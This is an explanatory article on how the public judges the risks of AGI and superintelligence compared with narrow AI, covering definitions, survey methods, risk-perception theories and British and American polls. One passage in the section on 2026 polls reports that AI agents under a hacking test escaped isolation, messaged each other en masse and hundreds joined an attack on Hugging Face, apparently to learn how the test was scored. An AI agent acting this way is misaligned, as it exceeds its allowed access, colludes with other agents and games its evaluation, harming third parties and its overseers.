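# How the public judges the risks of advanced AI compared with narrow AI

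## Narrow, general, superintelligent and sentient AI: what people are asked to judge

The study of public opinion on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is a young field in which pollsters and psychologists ask people how dangerous, useful and likely they think various AI systems are. Some of these systems already exist and do a specific job, such as reading medical scans. Others, which are hypothetical or only now emerging, would match people at nearly everything, surpass them, or have feelings. Researchers want to know whether people judge these advanced systems differently from narrow ones, and whether people's fears about AI affect their judgments more than their hopes do. They also want to know how much opinions depend on whether people expect a powerful machine to be hostile, indifferent or obedient.

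Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. One of the basic difficulties they listed is that AI is "a varied and shifting concept". Two people who both tell a pollster that AI frightens them may be thinking of quite different things, so the definitions come first.

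### The kinds of machine

Narrow AI is a system that people build or use for a limited set of tasks, such as a spam filter that can only sort mail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task about as well as a person. A firm could use a single AGI system for bookkeeping one month and train it as a chemist the next. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people in essentially every domain. For example, it would beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best negotiators at persuasion. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pleasure or pain. A companion robot would be sentient if it really felt lonely when its owner left, but not if it only produced sentences about loneliness.

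High-level machine intelligence is a survey researchers' term whose definition varies between studies. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans, told respondents that it exists once machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. These tasks included asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent asks, but excluded work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. In the chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe note that many people would call this human-level AI, and that an earlier survey of AI researchers had used a stricter definition, requiring machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Because their own definition covers machines collectively, a large set of narrow systems that together could do almost all these tasks might meet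 it, whereas AGI requires a single system with the whole range of abilities.

Breadth, ability, autonomy and feeling can vary independently. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and ability is how well it handles them. Autonomy is how far it acts without step-by-step direction, and feeling is whether it experiences anything. A chess program that beats every human player but can only play chess has superhuman ability with almost no breadth. A mouse presumably feels pain, though it cannot do algebra.

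| Kind of AI | Breadth | Ability | Autonomy | Feeling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a few | Any level | Unspecified | Unspecified | A spam filter |
| AGI | Any intellectual task | About human | Unspecified | Unspecified | One system that learns bookkeeping, then chemistry |
| High-level machine intelligence | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Above the median human | Unspecified | Unspecified | Machines that outdo the typical travel agent, and most other workers |
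| Superintelligence | Essentially every domain | Above people | Unspecified | Unspecified | A system better than the best mathematicians and the best negotiators |
| Sentient AI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Required | A robot that is really lonely |

Superintelligence is defined only by breadth and ability. A system could outthink every human and feel nothing. It could also lack initiative and answer questions only when asked. Philosophers have not settled whether great intelligence would in practice bring feeling with it.

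Pollsters often combine these properties. Before asking respondents whether they supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as computer systems that do what usually requires human intelligence and can do so "without explicit human instructions". This definition includes both ability and autonomy, so a respondent who opposed AI could have been objecting to either. People also tend to assume properties that a question leaves out. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a review of surveys from around the world, Zhang (2021) concluded that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to credit AI with human traits. In one British survey, a quarter of people took AI to mean robots. Someone asked about "AI smarter than humans" may therefore be judging a machine with wants and moods, although the question mentions only intelligence.

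Zhang and Dafoe's evidence suggests that the exact level of ability used to define advanced AI may not matter much for forecasts. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. In a July 2017 pilot with a different American sample, they had asked about "human-level AI", meaning computers with the intelligence of an average person, and the median answer was 44% by 2027. Both figures are far higher than those of experts surveyed at the time, and Zhang and Dafoe doubted that definitions could explain so large a gap. But both definitions are set at the level of a typical human, so the comparison doesn't show how people respond to a definition set above everyone's ability.

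### What people count as AI

Zhang and Dafoe also tested directly what people associate with the terms. In an experiment described in the chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, they randomly gave each respondent one of four terms: "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Respondents then ticked which of ten applications they thought used that technology. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined. All ten applications used AI or machine learning, so a fully informed respondent given the term "AI" should have ticked every box.

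Among respondents whose question used the term "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked Facebook photo tagging, Google Search, Google Translate, or Netflix and Amazon recommendations.

For nine of the ten applications, the share of respondents who ticked the item depended on the term they had seen, and the differences remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests in *Appendix C* of the survey. The effect was largest for industrial robots, while respondents ticked social robots at much the same rate whatever the term. With survey completion time held constant, respondents who saw "automation" ticked the most items, about one more than those who saw "AI". Those who saw "robotics" ticked about half an item fewer than the "AI" group.

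Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low counts. The first is that some respondents were not paying attention. Only 68% of those given the term "robotics" ticked industrial robots, which have the word in their name, and people who rushed the survey or left it open for hours ticked fewer items. The second is that many people knew little about the technology. The third is what the historian Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an application as AI once it becomes commonplace. Inattention surely contributed, but it should lower the count for every item about equally, so it cannot easily explain why many more people ticked social robots than Google Translate. The items that most people recognised either talk or move about by themselves, while the ones they missed work out of sight inside a web page.

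If that reading is right, people who are asked about "AI" in a poll overlook much of narrow AI and think mainly of the kind that most resembles a person. However, the data predate ChatGPT, and many people who would once have pictured a robot probably now picture a chatbot.

### How to read a poll

The first thing to check about a survey is how it found its respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, used a standing panel recruited from randomly drawn home addresses. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, usually for a small payment. Zhang and Dafoe's 2017 pilot, for example, used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Pollsters weight opt-in samples to match the country's mix of ages, incomes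 and so on. Weighting cannot fully correct for whatever made people volunteer, which in a survey about AI could well be ease with computers.

The margin of error measures how much a survey result could vary by chance, depending on who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 respondents split evenly between two answers, this is about 2 percentage points either way. Experiments divide the sample, which widens the margin. Each of the four groups in the term experiment had roughly 500 people, so the margin is about 4 points for a single percentage and about 6 for a difference between two groups. The margin doesn't include other errors, such as those caused by bad question wording, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

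Agree-disagree questions are a common case of the wording problem, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether AI or robots "require careful management", 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. It is hard to see why anyone would disagree with that statement, so the 82% is weak evidence of alarm. A question that makes people choose between two opposed statements is usually more informative.

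Finally, worry, estimated likelihood and support for a policy are different measures. Worry is a feeling, while an estimated likelihood is a belief about the world, and people are not very good at putting numbers on such beliefs. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave 15 separate global dangers average chances of between 45% and 69% within ten years. Taken literally, and treating the dangers as independent, these estimates imply about eight disasters in a decade, each significantly harming at least a tenth of humanity. The researchers suspect that people gravitated to the middle option, 40–60%, and advise against taking the numbers at face value.

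Support is a view about what somebody should do, and it need not follow from either of the others. In the same survey, 34% expected high-level machine intelligence to do harm on balance, but only 27% opposed developing it, so at least 7% of the sample expected harm and did not oppose development. A headline that "a third of Americans fear AI" could be based on any of these questions.

### The setting of the 2026 polls

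By 2026, respondents could base their judgements on more than films. AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, were in wide commercial use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27% a year earlier.

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. A brief investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

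Then the heads of AI companies began to call for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. A rise in worry between polls from spring and autumn 2026 could therefore be a reaction to the news as much as a considered view of superintelligence.

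On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. For now, the new name applies to everything federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, regardless of capability. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set.

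The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties, including pollsters. It does require the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could enact one.

Calling AI "SI" complicates survey research because "superintelligence" already had another meaning. In TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé warns of "brand confusion", noting that the technology world already uses the term for an intellect far beyond humans in virtually all domains. A pollster who asks about "superintelligence" after September 2026 may get answers about that hypothetical machine from some people and about today's chatbots from others. If people are calmer about the chatbots, measured fear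 of superintelligence would fall without anyone having changed their mind. The older meaning could also make people more afraid of ordinary software.

Partisanship may add to the confusion over terms, with some respondents answering according to their opinion of President Trump. Arnold & Porter report that Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House regards people who keep saying "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would disregard anyone who backed the new phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

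The size of these effects is uncertain. Dubé thinks the name is unlikely to catch on unless technology leaders adopt it. Zhang and Dafoe found that changing the label changed which applications people had in mind, but replacing "AI" with "robots" in the question about careful management made no measurable difference to the answers. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump proposed the name to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, so his campaign for it could not have affected polls taken before then. For later polls, it matters whether the pollster defined the term in the question itself.

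## Theories of why people might fear advanced machines more

People may judge superintelligence more harshly than a spam filter even when they know exactly which one a pollster means. Several theories would explain this, most of which psychologists developed for other subjects, such as nuclear power, prejudice and gambling. Applied to AI, most of them predict that people will fear advanced systems more, but they differ on why, and on how people's hopes will change as their fears grow.

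### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two ways to think about risk. One treats risk as an expected loss, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The other treats it as a perception, which researchers measure by having people rate hazards on scales. Nobody has accident statistics for estimating the expected loss from superintelligence, so researchers tend to rely on ratings.

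The rating approach goes back to *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The nine ratings formed two clusters. One, dread, covered hazards that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other, unfamiliarity (which the researchers called "unknown risk"), covered hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed. In later studies, including those behind Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread also included lack of control.

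Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk in 2013, dropping eight for inattention. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and the same two dimensions explained it. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, on a scale where the least risky item got 10, although cars kill or injure far more people every year. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and it now depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. The sample was small and opt-in, so the stable ranking is better evidence than any single score.

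AI wasn't among the 30 items, but it is easy to guess where some kinds would fall. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to everyone at once, and scientists can't say how likely it is. Most people expect a spam filter to do nothing worse than lose an email. The theory therefore predicts much more fear of advanced AI, but this prediction depends on the harms people associate with each machine, not on its breadth of ability. People would presumably dread a narrow system that launches missiles, and might feel calm about an AGI that they pictured doing the accounts. If a poll finds more fear of AGI than of narrow AI, the reason may be that respondents pictured worse disasters when asked about AGI.

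Zilberman (2026), in *AGI imagined*, a theoretical article about how AGI might learn social norms, predicts that the public will probably see less risk as AI becomes familiar and embedded in institutions. He has no data on this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes that little research has examined how people with different levels of familiarity assess such risks. The repeat of the 1978 study gives some reason to doubt Zilberman's prediction, because Americans' ranking of the items on the list barely changed after they had 35 more years to get used to them.

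Talking about a hazard may also make it seem worse. Jagiello and Hills, in *Bad News Has Wings*, argue that people distort information about risks as they pass it on, and that they may do this especially with dreaded risks. If so, fear of superintelligence could grow through conversation even while people become comfortable with their chatbots.

### Why useful things seem safer

People tend to regard the technologies they find useful as safer, although actual risks and benefits tend to go together to some extent, since people seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this perception as a consistent pattern across fields such as gene technology and nuclear energy. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, while smoking scored 13 for benefit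 and 56 for risk. However, the original 1978 study found little systematic relationship between perceived risks and benefits.

One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it. Someone who likes mobile phones will rate them as useful and safe without weighing up either. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reasoned that people would rely on this shortcut more when rushed. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate 23 items, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it, and this relationship was stronger under time pressure (an average correlation of −0.37, against −0.12 without it). For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was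 −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it. When the researchers instead calculated each student's correlation across items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and borderline statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew about a technology's risks or benefits and found that their judgement of the other moved in the opposite direction. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The result mostly held, but reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People might instead reason that a dangerous product can't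 be much good.

The affect heuristic predicts that whichever kind of AI seems riskier will also seem less useful. A vivid description of a machine takeover should therefore make people discount the cures that superintelligence might bring. Many people would struggle to say what superintelligence is for, but the exception in the replication suggests that this alone may not be enough to make them afraid of it.

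People may judge narrow AI more favourably than AGI partly because of the jobs mentioned in the questions they are asked. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) propose in *Are the robots taking over?* that positive views of AI typically concern specific applications, for instance in healthcare or education, and that opinion depends partly on whether people are considering general or specific uses. Questions about narrow AI usually mention a helpful job, such as finding tumours, while questions about AGI often mention none.

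### Machines with minds

A theory devised for hazards like nuclear power, which can't plan anything, may leave something out when the hazard could have intentions. Mind perception theory addresses this gap. In a survey published in 2007 by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people compared the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Most of the differences fell along two dimensions, agency (planning and self-control) and experience (feeling). People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God high on agency and low on experience. They gave the robot some agency but almost no experience.

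People tend to hold a being responsible for its actions if it has agency, and to care about harming it if it has experience. Most people see little of either in a spam filter, so when it deletes an important message they blame the software company or bad luck. Superintelligence seems to involve extreme agency. A machine that can make plans better than any person could also carry out a harmful one, and the theory predicts that people will fear a machine more as they attribute more agency to it.

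The prediction about sentient AI is less clear. A machine that feels could suffer, which might make people protective of it. It could also come to resent its owners, or be kinder than an unfeeling machine because it knows what pain is. Experiments that vary agency and experience separately can help decide between these possibilities.

Hilliard and colleagues mention research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. They attribute this to the algorithm's lack of the sentience needed to discriminate on purpose. Mind perception theory treats acting on purpose as a matter of agency, so "sentience" here seems to cover both agency and the capacity to feel. The finding still suggests why people might be less hostile to narrow AI than to a machine that seems to have more of a mind.

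People can't tell from a machine's agency alone what it will do. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare, for example, would be an extraordinarily capable helper. The theory must therefore also include people's beliefs about the machine's goals. People could see a danger even if they didn't think those goals were hostile, since an indifferent machine might also harm them.

### Machines as rivals

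Walter Stephan and Cookie Stephan developed threat theory to explain prejudice. They argued that people dislike an outside group when they think it endangers them in material or symbolic ways. Someone might oppose immigration because newcomers compete for work or seem to change the national way of life. Researchers who apply the theory to machines usually distinguish realistic threat, which concerns safety, jobs and resources, from identity threat, which concerns what makes humans distinct.

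Narrow AI already poses realistic threats, as when a translation program costs a translator her income. But she can retrain, at least in principle, because the program does only one job. AGI could also do any new desk job she chose, and a superintelligence could do it better than she could from the first day. Realistic threat should therefore increase with an AI's breadth and ability.

Identity threat, unlike realistic threat, concerns people's sense of what makes humans distinctive. When computers beat the best chess players, people could decide that chess had never been essential to being human and point to creativity or humour instead. As AI's abilities broaden, fewer such traits remain. Feeling may be the last, which would make sentient AI an identity threat even if it had no power. Any unease about a helpless robot that really grieved, for example, would be hard to explain as realistic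 threat, because the robot would take nobody's job.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire for measuring perceived threats from AI in three areas of use, treats perceiving a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear. For example, a person who is about to retire might think that AGI endangers jobs in general without being afraid of it.

Threat theory probably does not fit narrow AI, because it describes relations between groups, and few people regard tools such as spam filters as a rival group. People probably have to see some mind in machines before they can see them as rivals. If so, threat theory depends partly on mind perception, and the two should be hard to separate in practice.

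### Hope and fear together

According to the ambivalence account, hope and fear can rise together, whereas the affect heuristic implies that hope should fall when fear rises. Ambivalence means holding strong positive and strong negative attitudes to the same thing at once, and on this account a machine with more mind gives people more reason for both. A spam filter can do little good or harm, but an AI that can invent a cure for cancer can probably also invent a poison, and one that understands its owner's moods can comfort her or manipulate her.

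This affects how researchers should ask their questions. On a single scale from "very bad" to "very good", a person who is torn between hope and terror may choose the middle, as will a person who doesn't care. Separate scales can distinguish them. Psychologists often combine the two scores into an index of ambivalence:

(*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Here *P* is the strength of the positive attitude and *N* the strength of the negative one. On scales from 1 to 7, someone who rates both hope and fear at 6 scores 6, and someone who rates both at 1 scores 1. Someone who rates hope at 1 and fear at 6 scores −1.5, because her opinion is strong but not mixed. The ambivalence account predicts higher scores for advanced AI than for narrow AI.

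The ambivalence account can be correct even if people who are more hopeful about a machine tend to fear it less. Suppose that average hope and average fear both rise from 2 to 5 when the question changes from a spam filter to a superintelligence. Among the people asked about superintelligence, the most hopeful could still be the least afraid. The ambivalence account would then explain why both averages rose, while the affect heuristic would explain the negative correlation among people. To test the ambivalence account, a researcher has to measure hope and fear separately for several machines.

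### Loss aversion

Even if hopes and fears are equally strong, people may not give them equal weight in the final judgement. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In its standard form, the theory gives the subjective value *v* of gaining or losing an amount *x* as:

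*v*(gain of *x*) = *x*^0.88

*v*(loss of *x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 means that each further unit matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both in 1992 from the choices that 25 graduate students made between sums of money. Later estimates of the factor vary considerably, and many are lower.

A technology with a 10% chance of producing a gain of 100, a 10% chance of producing a loss of 100, and otherwise no effect has an expected value of zero. In prospect theory, a gain of 100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and an equal loss counts 2.25 times as much. The gain therefore contributes 0.10 × 57.5, or about 5.8, and the loss contributes 0.10 × −2.25 × 57.5, or about −12.9. The sum is about −7.2, so a loss-averse person would turn the technology down. To break even, the chance of the gain would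 have to rise to 22.5% (2.25 × 10%), or its size would have to rise to about 251.

This calculation leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that describes how people treat small chances as if they were larger. Including it, with the usual estimates, would inflate both terms and make the total more negative.

Loss aversion applies to both narrow and advanced AI, but its effect is larger when the stakes are higher. If the possible gain and loss were 10 each instead of 100, with the same 10% chances, the total would be only about −0.9. A technology with larger stakes therefore looks worse, even when its possible benefits grow as fast as its possible harms. The exponent limits this effect, because a loss ten times as large feels only about 7.6 times as bad. No one knows whether a function that fits students' choices about money also describes feelings about the end of humanity.

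Apart from loss aversion, people can give more weight to a feared outcome because they think it is more likely or would be bigger. A survey that finds more concern than excitement about AI can't identify the cause unless it holds the perceived likelihood and size of the outcomes constant.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *AI Perceptions Across Cultures*, came close to measuring the relative weights of risk and benefit directly. They asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate a random selection from 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, then estimated how strongly the perceived risk and benefit of each statement predicted its overall value. In the Chinese sample, the two coefficients were almost equal in size, at −0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit. In the German sample, the benefit coefficient was about twice as large, at 0.72 against −0.34 for risk. These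 results fit poorly with a simple version of the loss-aversion explanation, which predicts a larger coefficient for risk. They are far from decisive, however, because the researchers found participants through their own social networks, and one point of risk on a rating scale may not represent the same amount as one point of benefit.

### Weighing extinction without a bias

A person could put extinction ahead of every promised benefit without being biased, because extinction cannot be reversed and a delayed benefit can still arrive. If humanity waits ten years to build a superintelligence that turns out to be safe, people get its cures ten years late. Waiting keeps open the choice of whether to build it, and gives researchers time to find out whether it would be safe or would kill everyone.

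*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains part of this argument. It responds to the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is a real risk, and that ignoring the experts' warnings would be foolish given how much could be lost. This reply relies on the size of the loss. If the loss were also irreversible, people could not learn from the mistake.

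The main objection to delaying advanced AI is that some people alive now who would benefit from it will die before a cautious society builds it. A cure that arrives in ten years would not help a patient who will die in three, and her death is as irreversible as anyone else's.

Supporters and opponents of delaying advanced AI can both argue in terms of lives saved. Suppose a ten-year delay would lead to 80 million deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is also equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Among people alive today, the delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, including those from old age, the delay would lead to closer to 600 million deaths, and the threshold would be about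 7.5 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

The dispute therefore depends mainly on what AI would cure, what the delay would achieve and whose lives count. A delay leads to deaths without any benefit if nobody uses it to make AI safer, or if it merely hands the lead to a less careful developer. None of these considerations involves overweighting losses, so a respondent who fears extinction more than she hopes for cures isn't necessarily loss averse. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could ask about setbacks from which society would recover. Loss aversion predicts that people would still weigh such a setback more heavily than an equal gain, but the argument from irreversibility would not apply.

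### Hopes and fears from fiction

People have encountered advanced AI mostly in stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, with control as the link between the hope and the fear in each pair.

The hope for immortality, or a much longer life, goes with the fear of inhumanity, or losing one's identity. Someone who copied her mind into a machine might live for ever but no longer be herself. The hope for ease, or a life free of work, goes with the fear of obsolescence, or becoming redundant. In the film *WALL·E*, machines look after people so thoroughly that the people hardly walk. The hope for gratification, in which AI satisfies people's desires, goes with the fear of alienation, in which people no longer need one another. The hero of *Her* falls in love with his operating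 system. The hope for dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over others, goes with the fear of an uprising, in which AI turns on its owners, as the defence network does in *The Terminator*.

The pairs fit the ambivalence account well because the same ability produces both the hope and the fear. They also suggest why people might think of advanced AI in more dramatic terms than narrow AI. Software that does one job could bring some ease or obsolescence, but only a machine with a will of its own could stage an uprising.

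Many writers claim that such stories shape public opinion, but the evidence is thin. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020, who felt that the dominant stories mislead the public by presenting AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. These opinions were informed, but the study didn't measure the effect. Hilliard and colleagues also blame films such as *I, Robot* for what they call mass hysteria, and cite the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They don't test the claim, and the signatures don't show whether the signatories got the idea from a film. Two of the paper's three authors also work for Holistic AI, an AI governance company, and the paper recommends AI assurance and monitoring as part of the remedy for public fear.

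Some evidence points the other way. Brauner and colleagues describe a study of three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, which found more favourable than unfavourable portrayals, although worry about loss of control grew in later years. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans more readily recognise social robots than Google Translate as AI. This is consistent with films having taught people what AI looks like, but people who had never seen a film might also notice a talking robot more readily than a web page.

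It is also unclear whether science fiction makes people fear AI or reflects fears they already have. Writers may choose machine uprisings because audiences already find them frightening, and people who worry about AI may seek out films about it. A survey that found science fiction fans to be more afraid than other people, or less afraid, would therefore not show that the fiction was the cause. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either a film about a machine uprising or something unrelated, then measure their opinions some weeks later, once the film's immediate effect had worn off.

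### Predictions to test

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The most useful results will be those that some of them predict and others don't.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity | People fear advanced AI more because they expect its harms to be uncontrollable and catastrophic | The difference in fear remains when the described harms are identical |
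| Affect heuristic | The kind of AI that seems riskier also seems less useful | The same kind of AI seems both riskier and more useful |
| Mind perception | Fear rises with a machine's agency; feeling has a separate effect | Fear stays the same whatever mind the machine has |
| Realistic and identity threat | Broad ability raises fears about jobs and safety; humanlike feeling causes unease even without power | People are untroubled by a sentient but powerless machine |
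| Ambivalence | More mind raises hope and fear together | Hope falls as fear rises from one machine to the next |
| Loss aversion | A feared outcome outweighs an equally large and likely gain, even if society can recover | People weigh recoverable losses and equal gains alike |
| Irreversibility | A feared outcome gets extra weight only if it is permanent | Recoverable losses get the same extra weight |
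| Influence of fiction | Random exposure to stories of machine rebellion produces lasting fear | Exposure has no lasting effect |

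## Polls that compare advanced AI with narrow AI

Most of the theories predict that people will judge advanced AI more harshly than narrow AI. A fair test would ask the same people the same question about both kinds, but pollsters have rarely done this. Most polls that name AGI or superintelligence have no matching question about narrow AI, so researchers have to compare answers from surveys with different wording and respondents. The closest to a fair test was conducted in Britain in 2023.

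### Comfort with more and less intelligent AI

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,082 adults in Great Britain online between 1 and 4 December 2023. In presenting the results, it defined AGI as AI that can accomplish any intellectual task that a human or an animal can, and contrasted it with tools such as ChatGPT, which it regarded as built for a narrow range of tasks. Among respondents, 43% thought the arrival of human-level AI would make society worse, and 26% thought it would make society better. Half expected AGI to be good for businesses, but 57% expected it to be bad for workers.

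The 43% has no equivalent figure for narrow AI, so it can't show that people think worse of AGI. But YouGov also asked the same people how comfortable they were with AI at three levels of intelligence.

| AI compared with the average human | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 47% | 38% |
| Equally intelligent | 37% | 50% |
| More intelligent | 26% | 60% |

Comfort fell by 10 points at the first step and 11 at the second. These drops are too large to be chance, and differences between samples can't explain them. People seem to grow uneasy gradually as machines get smarter, with no sudden drop in comfort at the human level. However, the three questions plainly form a scale, and some respondents may have graded their answers to match.

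Much of the discomfort has nothing to do with superior intelligence. The 38% who disliked even the least intelligent AI probably disliked the smarter kinds too, in which case extra intelligence accounts for only 22 points of the final 60%.

YouGov's scale measures how intelligent an AI is, but narrow AI is defined by the limited range of tasks it can do, so it isn't obvious where a respondent should put a superhuman chess program. YouGov also treats the top level, AI more intelligent than the average person, as superintelligence, though roughly half of all people meet that standard. The 60% may therefore understate how people would feel about a machine that outperformed everyone.

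### What a narrow system is for

Some narrow AI also worries many people. The British research organisation NatCen tracks concern about six specific AI technologies. In 2024/25, 59% of people were concerned about AI that assesses who is eligible for welfare, up from 44% in 2022/23, while 39% were concerned about facial recognition in policing. These levels aren't comparable with YouGov's, because NatCen measured concern and YouGov measured discomfort. But the 20-point gap between these two narrow systems is almost as wide as the 22-point gap in discomfort between YouGov's least and most intelligent AI.

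Americans also judge AI differently depending on its use. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found them divided over AI's effect on health care, but more expected harm than good in education.

The conditions of use can matter just as much. The research firm Public First (2024) found UK adults fairly evenly split over using AI to diagnose patients. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the diagnosis and to 65% if patients could choose whether to use the system, while over two-thirds opposed forcing it on them. Only people's control over the task differed between these cases. A poll that compares "AI for diagnosis" with "superintelligence" therefore compares much more than levels of ability.

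### British views on building superintelligence

In the same research, only 21% of UK adults thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, which Public First described as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Forty percent of respondents had not known that leading AI companies were pursuing this. When asked what superintelligence might lead to, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons, and about 27% thought it would radically accelerate economic growth. Public First did its fieldwork before the prime minister called the 2024 general election.

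People who dislike the goal of building advanced AI don't necessarily want to stop work on it. In Public First's polling, more than a third of respondents thought that development of advanced AI should continue at about its present pace, and a similar share wanted to slow it down. Only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, while 40% called such a ban a bad idea. It was the only policy tested that more people called a bad idea than wanted immediately.

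Support for banning advanced AI in particular seems to be much higher. ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on powerful AI, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16–17 January 2025. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 43 points more than the share who wanted to ban AI research in Public First's poll. Part of the gap comes from the answer options, because Public First let people say that a policy might be necessary later, and around half were open to a research ban at some point. A ban on all research would also stop work on things people want, such as medical AI. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many British adults would restrict advanced AI but not ordinary AI.

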